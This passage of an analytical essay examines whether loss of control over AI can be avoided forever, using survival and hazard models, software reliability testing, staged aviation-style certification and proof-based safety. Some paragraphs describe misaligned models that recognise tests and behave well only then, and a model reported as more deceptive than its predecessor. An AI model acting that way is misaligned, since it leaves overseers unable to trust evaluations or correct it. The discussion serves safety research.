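Survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

"Survival" here means only that no malfunction has caused loss of control. The chances of survival also multiply across systems in the same year if the systems fail independently.

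Suppose 1,000 AI systems each run for five years with the same hazard. That makes 5,000 system-years, so the chance that none fails is (1 − h)^5,000.

| Yearly hazard of each system | Chance of no failure in five years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% |

At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per year, a single system would run for 1,000 years on average before it failed, but a group of 1,000 systems would have about one failure a year. Cutting the hazard to a tenth can turn near-certain failure into probable survival, so premise 6 (that a system is unlikely to complete its service period without a malfunction) is hard to judge without some idea of the hazard's size. Even at a hazard of one in a million per year, 1,000 systems running for 1,000 years would have only about a 37% chance of no failure.

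Adding the hazards is often easier than multiplying the chances of survival. If the hazards are small and add up to H, the chance of survival is about e^−H. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, derives the exact version by dividing time into ever smaller intervals. In the first row of the table, H is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, so the chance of survival is about e^−5, or 0.7%.

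Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this calculation to an irreversible loss of control. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives this level of risk as an example of a limit on the existential risk that each leading AI company may run. Gan studies such a limit only for the few years in which AI overtakes human experts. If the limit were permanent, a company that stayed at it would reach an even chance of catastrophe in less than six years, and its chance of getting through 50 years would be about 0.2%.

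### When "eventually" follows

Any risk, however small, will come true if it stays the same from year to year and people run it for long enough. If the world faced a one-in-a-million risk every year, its chance of survival would fall to half after about 700,000 years and keep falling towards zero.

But suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. It never reaches zero, yet the yearly hazards add up to only 2%, so the chance of *never* having a failure is about 98%. Stix and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard than necessary when they call every deployment a roll of the dice unless someone can guarantee that the probability of a catalyst is zero.

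For hazards below 100%, the chance of survival tends to zero if the hazards add up to infinity, and otherwise it stays above some positive level. Since 1 − h is never more than e^−h, the chance of surviving n years is at most e^−(h₁ + … + hₙ), which tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than 10%. The chance of a failure after that year can't exceed this sum, so the chance of survival from then on is at least 90%. Only finitely many years come before it, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the overall chance stays above zero.

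The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and 1%/t in year t. These hazards add up to infinity, so a failure is certain to happen eventually even though the hazard keeps falling. But the chance of survival is still about 93% after 1,000 years and 87% after a million, and it would take roughly 10^30 years to drop to 50%, so in a case like this the certainty of eventual failure has no practical importance.

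Standard statistical models of survival assume that the event will eventually happen. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) explains that they concern events that occur once and only once, which means that the total hazard must be infinite. One way to justify this is to assume that whatever causes the event is inexhaustible. Anyone who applies such a model to loss of control is therefore assuming from the start that it will happen.

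*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to catastrophes that end human civilisation or ruin it for good. It concludes that such a catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world is on track "to grow ever safer". Freezing technology at its present level wouldn't achieve this. If that level carries any hazard, people face the same hazard every year, and the total over time is infinite. Similarly, a world that stopped improving its AI systems but kept using dangerous ones would eventually lose control of them. To prevent that, it would have to take away their access or retire them.

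The hazard could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy in which transformative AI drives growth and nobody reduces the danger of extinction. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it each year. If it rose from zero by 0.01 percentage points a year, the expected time to extinction under the paper's formula would be about 125 years, compared with 10,000 years for a constant hazard of 0.01% a year. In another version, the hazard levels off at a maximum, but its sum over all future years is still infinite.

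The hazard can also rise because controls decay. Barrett and colleagues warn that weaknesses can build up in a control system long before it fails, after which it is often only a matter of time before some event exposes them. They recommend regular audits, a check on every change, and addressing the decay itself rather than the event that exposed it.

### Flaws that systems share

The figures for 1,000 systems apply only if the systems fail independently. If the systems were copies, so that either all fail or none do, a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000 would give a 99.5% chance of no failure in five years, instead of 0.7%.

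Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, meaning one that will sooner or later cause loss of control. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 100 systems are sound is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If the systems all run on one model, and so all share the flaw or all lack it, that chance is 90%. The average number of flawed systems is ten in both cases, but with independent flaws the number is usually close to ten, while with a shared flaw it is usually zero and occasionally 100.

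Sharing a model thus makes it more likely that all the systems are safe, but it also means that a failure would affect more of them. A more realistic case is in between, with the 100 systems running on, say, five models from different companies. If the flaws of those models were independent, there would be a 59% chance that all the systems were sound. The true figure might be higher, because companies train their models on similar data and copy each other's methods, so the flaws may not be independent.

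Whether sharing one model is safer than using many different ones also depends on how much harm one flawed system can do. If any one flawed system can cause loss of control, sharing is safer. But suppose each flawed system does $50 million of damage, and all of them do it at the same time. More than 28 systems would have to be flawed to pass the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. The chance of that is less than one in a million if flaws occur independently, but 10% if all the systems share one model, so using different models is safer in this case.

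### Software with no fault to find

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) builds a theory of aircraft certification on the fact that long use can reveal a fault only if there is one. The official aim for commercial aircraft is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That lifetime can include between 100 million and a billion flights, and the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million when the paper was written. Even a small fixed risk from software on every flight would make this aim very hard to meet.

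Rushby and colleagues therefore separate two possibilities. With probability p, the software contains no fault that could ever cause a failure of the severity in question. Otherwise it is faulty and fails on each demand (each flight, for instance) with probability q. The chance of surviving n demands is then:

Survival = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't contain n, so the probability of survival never falls below p, however long the software stays in use. If p is 0.9 and q is 1 in 1,000, the probability of survival is about 94% after 1,000 demands and 90% after 10,000. If the software certainly contained the fault, it would be 37% after 1,000 demands and 0.005% after 10,000.

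This is a problem for premise 6, because a long service period alone doesn't make failure nearly certain. Stix and colleagues would also have to show that p is low, and minor faults don't lower p.

The formula is much less useful for the whole world's AI systems, because p describes one fixed piece of software. If 100 different systems each had a p of 0.9 and their faults were independent, the floor for all of them together would be 0.003%, as with the fatal flaws. Retraining a model may also introduce a fault that the old version lacked, so the result depends on how the chance of a new fatal fault changes from one version to the next. If that chance were 10% for the first version and halved with each new one, the probability that no version ever had a fatal fault would be about 81%. If it stayed at 10%, that probability would fall toward zero as versions accumulated.

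Estimating p for an AI system is a separate problem. The second term is also a problem because it treats demands as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that there is often good reason to expect one failure to make another more likely, and that small departures from independence can significantly change cautious predictions. For example, an AI system running a power grid in a heatwave would face many similar and difficult demands in a row.

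The formula also shows why a falling failure rate can be misleading. The longer a system runs without failing, the less likely it is to be one of the faulty ones, so its failure rate appears to fall even though nobody has improved it.

Researchers have met this problem with AI agents. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human work. The length of task it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third of the length it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). Ord now thinks the hazard falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data can't show this. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and those still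 running are mostly doing easy ones. The average hazard then falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Researchers can find out which explanation is right by running the same task many times, but they can't do this for loss of control over AI because they can't rerun history.

Even if the decline is real, it is too slow to avoid failure forever. The curves in these later analyses have the form S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of no failure by time t, s sets the timescale, and a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls over time. An analysis by Hamilton that the paper cites puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. For any κ above zero, (t/s)^κ grows without limit as t increases, so S(t) still tends to zero. These are failures to complete ordinary tasks, which are poor evidence about catalysts, but they are a real case in which a hazard may be falling too slowly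 to prevent eventual failure.

### A perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, thinks people can keep up with the dangers of AI for a while but not indefinitely. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling superintelligence (AI superior to all humans in all domains) to building "a perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. A superintelligence would keep learning, changing itself and dealing with hostile people. Since nobody gets a second chance after extinction, developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, then keep it free of them for a hundred years or more.

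Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this argument into premises. They found that Yampolskiy relies on an unstated one, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That is surely true, but a world with buggy software can still be safe if no bug is catastrophic. Fridman made a similar objection in the interview, that it is a big leap from unintended behaviour to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that today's failures are small because today's systems can't do more damage. This is a good reason to expect worse accidents from more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that every bug in them would be catastrophic.

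Yampolskiy said that mathematical proofs might bring people to 99.9% and then closer to 100%, but never all the way, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem. Such a system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If each carried the same small risk, that risk would have to be below about one in five quintillion (5 × 10^18) for the system to have even odds of getting through the century without a failure.

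But 99.9% could mean that 99.9% of decisions are safe, in which case the system would probably fail within a few microseconds. It could also mean that people are 99.9% sure the system contains no fatal fault. In that case, by Rushby and colleagues' formula, the system's chance of survival never drops below 99.9%, however many decisions it makes. A proof about a whole program is closer to the second meaning, so if the program stays the same, the billion decisions a second add little to the argument.

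Yampolskiy's stronger point is that the AI system won't stay the same. The essay *designing for perpetual control* quotes him from 2024 as saying that AI researchers are in effect promising a device that will always guarantee "that the new iteration is just as safe". Suppose each new version has an independent 99.9% chance of being free of fatal faults. The chance that all of them are free of such faults is 37% after 1,000 versions and practically zero after 10,000. Each version therefore has to be safer than the last, by enough to keep the sum of the risks finite. The exception is a version that inherits its predecessor's soundness, since it adds no new risk.

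The comparison with perpetual motion is a stronger claim than this. Physicists rule out such machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law stops a hazard from halving every year. Yampolskiy mentioned a survey of about 50 impossibility results from various fields, but said they "may or may not be relevant" to AI.

Koçak and colleagues compare his view with that of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks such dangers are manageable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures following each breakthrough as they have in the past. The two men agree on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capable systems will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun's view doesn't require complete safety, because he can accept a few damaging accidents as long as people recover and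 learn from them.

### Three barriers to near-perfect safety

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give more specific reasons to doubt that safety can stay ahead of danger, though they mainly argue that safety measures may make things worse by postponing the first failure until AI is more powerful. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They name three barriers, and each looks different when we consider its effect on the sum of the hazards.

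The first barrier is that every safety measure depends on a fallible bottleneck, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device that cuts the power, and these can realistically get only so reliable. If this is right, loss of control can't be avoided forever. Suppose that once a year, avoiding disaster depends on one person who makes the wrong decision one time in 10,000. The annual hazard then never falls below 0.01%, so its sum over all future years is infinite and failure is eventually certain, although the chance of failure would take nearly 7,000 years to reach 50%.

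One reply is to keep adding bottlenecks. If the world added one more independent check every year, and each check missed one dangerous case in ten, the hazard would be 10% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. People would have an 89% chance of never failing, even if no individual check improved. But this reply assumes that the checks fail independently, and the programs that Ron and colleagues combined often shared their mistakes. If one case in a million gets past every check for the same reason, more checks of that kind won't push the hazard below one in a million.

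The second barrier is the difficulty of perfection, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing harm doesn't take such precision, because almost any random use of great power does damage.

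Suppose that reducing the hazard to a tenth takes ten times as much safety work in total. If people do the same amount of work each year, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, and the total hazard over all time is infinite. If the reduction takes more than ten times the work, the hazard falls even more slowly. But if the yearly amount of work keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the hazard falls by a roughly constant proportion each year, and the total hazard is finite. The barrier therefore rules out lasting safety only if safety work stops growing at some point, or if growing danger cancels its effect. Gan notes that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so AI-assisted safety work could grow rapidly for a time, though not forever with finite resources.

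The third barrier is fluctuation. AI's growing abilities might be used for safety, but they can also cause harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and with powerful systems a brief imbalance may be enough to cause harm. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor, who both keep getting stronger. Even if Superman is ahead most of the time, Luthor could win during a brief lapse.

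This argument depends heavily on the balance between safety and danger. Suppose safety starts ten points ahead and its lead grows or shrinks by one point each year. If both are equally likely, the lead is certain to disappear eventually. If the lead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that it ever disappears is only about 1.7%, or (2/3)^10. A small lasting advantage for either side therefore makes a very large difference. People would need to know whether safety or danger is growing faster, and they can't learn that from the idea of random fluctuation.

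### How the hazard could fall

Engineers in other fields have often made a technology safer by studying its failures. If the goal is never to lose control of AI, AI engineers can learn only from near misses, because a failure large enough to count as loss of control would already mean failing at that goal. Suppose AI systems contain ten serious faults. Each has a 90% chance of being harmless when it first appears, and engineers then remove it for good. The chance of never losing control is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each fault had a 99% chance instead, the result would be 90%. With 100 faults, the two figures would be 0.003% and 37%.

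Good warnings and few faults therefore both matter, and new models may bring new faults. The break-in at Hugging Face was probably such a warning. Shared models help because one near miss can reveal a flaw in every copy. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that human organisations may apply such lessons too slowly to keep up with AI, and that every further incident is another chance of catastrophe. They call it somewhat naive to hope that one severe failure would end dangerous development altogether, but admit that they have no decisive argument against that hope.

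AI could also do the safety research. In the podcast, Yampolskiy argued that ten times the computing power gives better AI, but ten times the money for a safety organisation doesn't give ten times the safety. The AI agents' success in Chen and colleagues' study is some evidence against this, but only for failures people already know how to measure.

Gan models what safety research could achieve if it works, assuming that safety knowledge accumulates and each additional unit halves the hazard. By the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed until it dominates top human experts would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. The final AI system's hazard would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would need about 5.8 halvings to reach the limit. If they devoted all computing power to safety, one halving would take 2.9 months and all 5.8 would take at least 17 months.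 Under one policy that starts with safety research and then resumes development, the risk is 8% even if the research is less productive than the Project's judgments imply.

These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, as Gan makes clear. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The model also assumes that every halving of the hazard takes the same amount of knowledge, however small the hazard already is. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's comparison with darts implies instead that each step towards perfection is harder than the one before. Steady research can keep the total hazard finite if halvings stay equally difficult, but not if they get harder fast enough. No experiment has yet shown which is the case at the very low hazards that matter.

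Another reason for hope is that people may spend more on safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that under good policy the danger can rise at first and then fall. When people are poor, they accept risky technologies in order to consume more. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up some consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the total hazard is finite. But the early years still matter. A hazard of 20% a year for three years, followed by perfect safety, would leave a 51% chance of survival.

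They admit that their simplest model gives no reason to expect safer technology. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the idea of a temporary dangerous period without defending it strongly. The argument seems even weaker for bounded loss of control. A very rich society might spend heavily to avoid extinction but tolerate an occasional $2 billion theft by an AI system, especially if the systems earned far more than that. Such a society might survive forever without being completely safe.

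In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as people stay in a certain condition, like the risk of an asteroid impact for a planet without defences. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it is the same whether the move is fast or slow. In Gan's model, using a capable AI system is a state risk and developing a stronger one is a step risk. A pause in development removes the step risk for as long as the pause lasts, but the state risk continues.

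A risk taken only once doesn't accumulate over time. If moving to superintelligence carried a 20% risk and nothing afterwards carried any, people would have an 80% chance of permanent safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He uses the comparison to argue that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk. It also suggests that most of the danger comes from one operation, after which the patient can expect to be well.

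*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a danger that keeps returning, because every change to a system reopens the possibility of loss of control and there is no last change. Even if the changes stopped, the remaining AI systems would still be in use and could simply malfunction in any year. For the danger to end with the transition, those systems would have to find and repair faults in themselves and each other faster than new faults appeared, and keep getting better at it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that the systems could do this, because the abilities they would use to repair each other could also do harm.

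## Whether lasting safety can be shown in advance

Even if the yearly risk of losing control fell fast enough to keep people safe forever, they might be unable to know it. Premise 7 is that nobody can show in advance that no pure malfunction will occur. This would require a positive case that such a malfunction is impossible, which Stix and colleagues consider "extraordinarily difficult" in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

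Broadly, one can try to show in advance that an AI system will stay safe either by running it many times to see whether it fails or by reasoning from its design that it can't.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing each of n independent tests, and it passes them all. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is below 5% if p is higher than about 3/n. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. After 1,000 passed tests, the limit is 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million passed tests, and no number of tests would bring the limit down to zero.

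Predicting future failures takes a further assumption about how likely each failure rate was before testing began. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the chance of n + m clean tests in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing by the chance that the first n are clean, 1/(n + 1), gives:

Chance that the next m tests are clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Suppose every test has the same unknown chance of failure, and all values of that chance are considered equally likely before testing. After 1,000 clean tests, there is then a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, a 9% chance for the next 10,000, and a 0.1% chance for the next million. Under this assumption, a clean record is useful evidence about a future of similar length but nearly worthless for a much longer one.

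However, the assumption is biased against lasting safety because it gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. The fault-freeness formula of Rushby and colleagues includes that possibility. Suppose an engineer starts with a 10% belief that a system has no fatal fault, and otherwise considers all failure rates equally likely. After 1,000 clean tests, the engineer should be 99% sure that the system has no fatal fault.

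Clean tests show far less about safety than they seem to if we assume that most faulty systems fail constantly, since a few tests would exclude such systems. Suppose an engineer is 10% confident that a system has no faults, and that a faulty system would fail once in a million uses. Then 1,000 clean tests raise the engineer's confidence to only 10.01%. Developers usually notice faults that cause trouble every day, so the faults that could lead to loss of control are probably closer to the rare kind.

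The tests may not be independent either. Salako and Muhammad calculate the most pessimistic forecast that fits an engineer's limited beliefs about a system. If tests are independent, even this forecast improves with every test the system passes. But 1,000 trips by a self-driving car on the same empty road are closer to one independent test than to 1,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how an engineer who suspects this kind of dependence should interpret test results. They found that in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because scattered failures are a sign that the tests vary, while an unbroken run of successes may be one long lucky streak. They also found that testing is futile unless the engineer starts with a certain level of confidence, because without it good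 results will eventually reduce the confidence that a cautious engineer can justify.

### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because they needed failure rates far below any they could observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

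Engineers might hope to shorten this by removing bugs one at a time, measuring how much the failure rate drops each time and projecting the trend forwards. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

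Common faults show up first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

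Repairs make prediction even harder. Most prediction models assume that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards, and they conclude that engineers cannot validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

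Engineers can still measure software reliability in some cases. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) demonstrates this for at least one meaningful case, though he doubts it would be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the required level of reliability. Most aircraft systems receive ten or more inputs a second, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

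Testing many copies at once might help AI developers somewhat. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive aircraft system, but an AI company can run many more copies of a model. With a million copies, the wait for one failure in the example would drop from 1.14 million years to a little over one year. The number of tests may therefore be a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft. A bigger obstacle is that the tests have to resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can't predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because they don't know how to compare the demands of the two.

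### Estimating rare outputs

Language models' partly random answers add a difficulty that Butler and Finelli's systems didn't have. A model may handle a request safely in a test and the same request unsafely a week later.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single test can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They did not try to trick the models into answering. First, they had each model answer by always picking the most probable next token, which produces one answer per request. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another AI model judge which were harmful.

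| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's own mistakes may account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than this, though the judge may make fewer mistakes with Olmo's answers than with other models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

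Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they also tested a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

Estimated risk = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under original model / probability under unsafe model)

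Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's estimated risk of giving a harmful answer is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

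The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the question 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimated risk for one version was 28%. A precise estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence of the risk for another that means almost the same thing.

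Developers need some way to predict, from the requests they test, how a model will behave on the requests it will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose extrapolating from the worst requests in a test set. They estimate how likely each request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest estimates and extend it to a larger number of requests. For example, they might use the growth in risk from the worst 1% of requests to the worst 0.1% to predict the risk from the worst 0.001%.

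A test of this method used up to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the most dangerous request among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Errors of that size may be tolerable for planning, but forecasts with such errors are far from guaranteeing safety. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. That assumption fails if people start using the model for something new.

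Neither study is strong evidence about loss of control. Angell and colleagues tested small models that didn't reason at length before answering, and each exchange ended after one reply. A model that writes a xenophobic paragraph once in 10,000 attempts has done what the user asked, and people can still stop it. An event that triggers loss of control might require a long series of actions by a system with broad access. Such an event could be much rarer than a bad paragraph, or much more common if the system has a stable harmful goal.

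Both methods also need someone to decide beforehand what counts as harmful. They can find a known kind of failure that is too rare for ordinary tests to catch, which leaves fewer possible surprises. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* is mostly concerned with malfunctions that nobody has thought of, which a judge can't count.

### How aviation gets round the problem

Airlines fly with software whose reliability nobody could demonstrate beforehand. The Airbus A320 was unusually dependent on digital flight controls when it entered service. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software.

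Rushby and colleagues explain why this can be reasonable. Flight tests before certification might include only about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may eventually make a billion. But on the first day, regulators need enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, rather than for all billion flights. If those months pass without a failure, regulators have a much longer record to support the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping".

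The calculation depends on how far ahead each step extends. Suppose careful design and inspection have made a regulator 90% confident that the software has no catastrophic fault. If it does have one, assume the fault causes failures at whatever rate makes the forecast worst.

| Future flights, compared with clean flights so far | Lowest chance that all the future flights are clean |
|---|---|
| The same number | 97% |
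| 9 times as many | 93% |
| 99 times as many | 90.5% |

Ten new aircraft that each make five flights a day would complete about 9,000 flights in six months, nine times the 1,000 test flights. The regulator could be at least 93% confident that those six months would be safe. If they were, it would have 10,000 clean flights to support its confidence in the next period. But over a much longer period, the clean flights would barely raise its confidence above the original 90%, because a rare enough fault would not have shown up in any of them.

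A record of clean flights therefore can't replace initial confidence in the software. If the regulator started out 10% confident instead of 90%, clean flights would be much less reassuring. Aviation authorities get their initial confidence from how manufacturers develop and check the software. For the most critical software, the standard that Rushby and colleagues discuss has 71 objectives.

Rushby and colleagues present this as a theory to test against the views of certifiers, and they don't claim that regulators perform the calculation. But they say nobody could feasibly gather enough evidence at certification to predict the whole lifetime of an aircraft type. Aviation supports premise 7 here, because regulators never show in advance that an aircraft will be safe for its entire service life. Instead, they repeatedly accept the risk for a shorter period, each time with more evidence.

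### Whether AI could be certified in stages

An AI company could copy part of this. It could give a few customers limited access to a new model, wait, and extend the access if nothing went wrong. Experience might accumulate faster than in aviation, since a million copies running for a week would add up to over 19,000 years of operation.

But the method relies on the software staying the same. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a model may be obsolete by the time it completes its first six-month stage. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work on carrying confidence over from an old system to a new one, but this requires evidence that the new one is no worse. Developers can't take that for granted with AI models. For example, Rai reported that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests.

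The model's access also changes, and according to Stix and colleagues, every such change reopens the possibility of losing control. A year of sorting newsletters without a mistake is weak evidence that the same model can safely run a power grid. In aviation, early flights are better evidence about later ones because the aircraft and routes stay similar. AI systems are often deployed in stages so that their access can be widened at each one, which makes the record from earlier stages less relevant.

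Whoever designs the first stage has to decide how much access to give the system. If it has too little access to do serious harm, its clean record doesn't show how it would behave with more. If it has enough for a realistic trial, its first failure could be the loss of control that the trial was supposed to prevent. Simulations partly solve this problem because a system can make disastrous decisions in them without real consequences, but the test is realistic only if the system doesn't know it is in a simulation.

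Some AI systems may be able to tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that this awareness can undermine safety assessments, and argued that evaluators need deeper access to the models' internals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, as an aligned model would, so even after a million passed tests the chance that it is misaligned is still 10%.

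The problem is less severe if the model sometimes mistakes a test for real use. If it does so in one test in 100 and misbehaves each time, 1,000 tests would reveal about ten cases of misbehavior. A clean record across all 1,000 would then reduce the 10% suspicion to about one in 200,000. Developers may therefore gain more from a few realistic tests than from a huge number of obvious ones, though a cautious system might behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested.

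Policy could reduce these obstacles. A government could require companies to keep a model unchanged for years before giving it control of critical infrastructure, and to restart the wait after any significant update. This would bring AI closer to aviation but make it considerably less useful. Even then, no record of safe operation, however long, would prove that the model would stay safe forever.

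### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which testing cannot do. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without checking every pair. If engineers could prove in the same way that a program never performs a certain action, the proof would cover even dangerous inputs too rare to show up in testing.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to control AI much more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do something that is provably impossible. In their proposal, people write down the requirements, and a powerful AI system finds a program that meets them and a proof that it does. A small, simple program then checks the proof. Checking a proof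 is far easier than finding one, so people wouldn't have to trust or understand the AI system that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs code only if it has a valid proof. They hope AI can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this certificate. For a power grid, the world model might describe the power stations, lines and demand for electricity, and the specification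 might forbid any action that could overload a line. The certificate can give an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than rule one out.

One common objection comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every interesting question about what programs do. For example, suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program will ever wipe a disk. If we changed a harmless program to wipe the disk after it finishes, the checker's answer would show whether the original program finishes, which Turing proved is impossible to determine in general. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses a similar argument to conclude that no algorithm can always determine whether an AI system would harm people.

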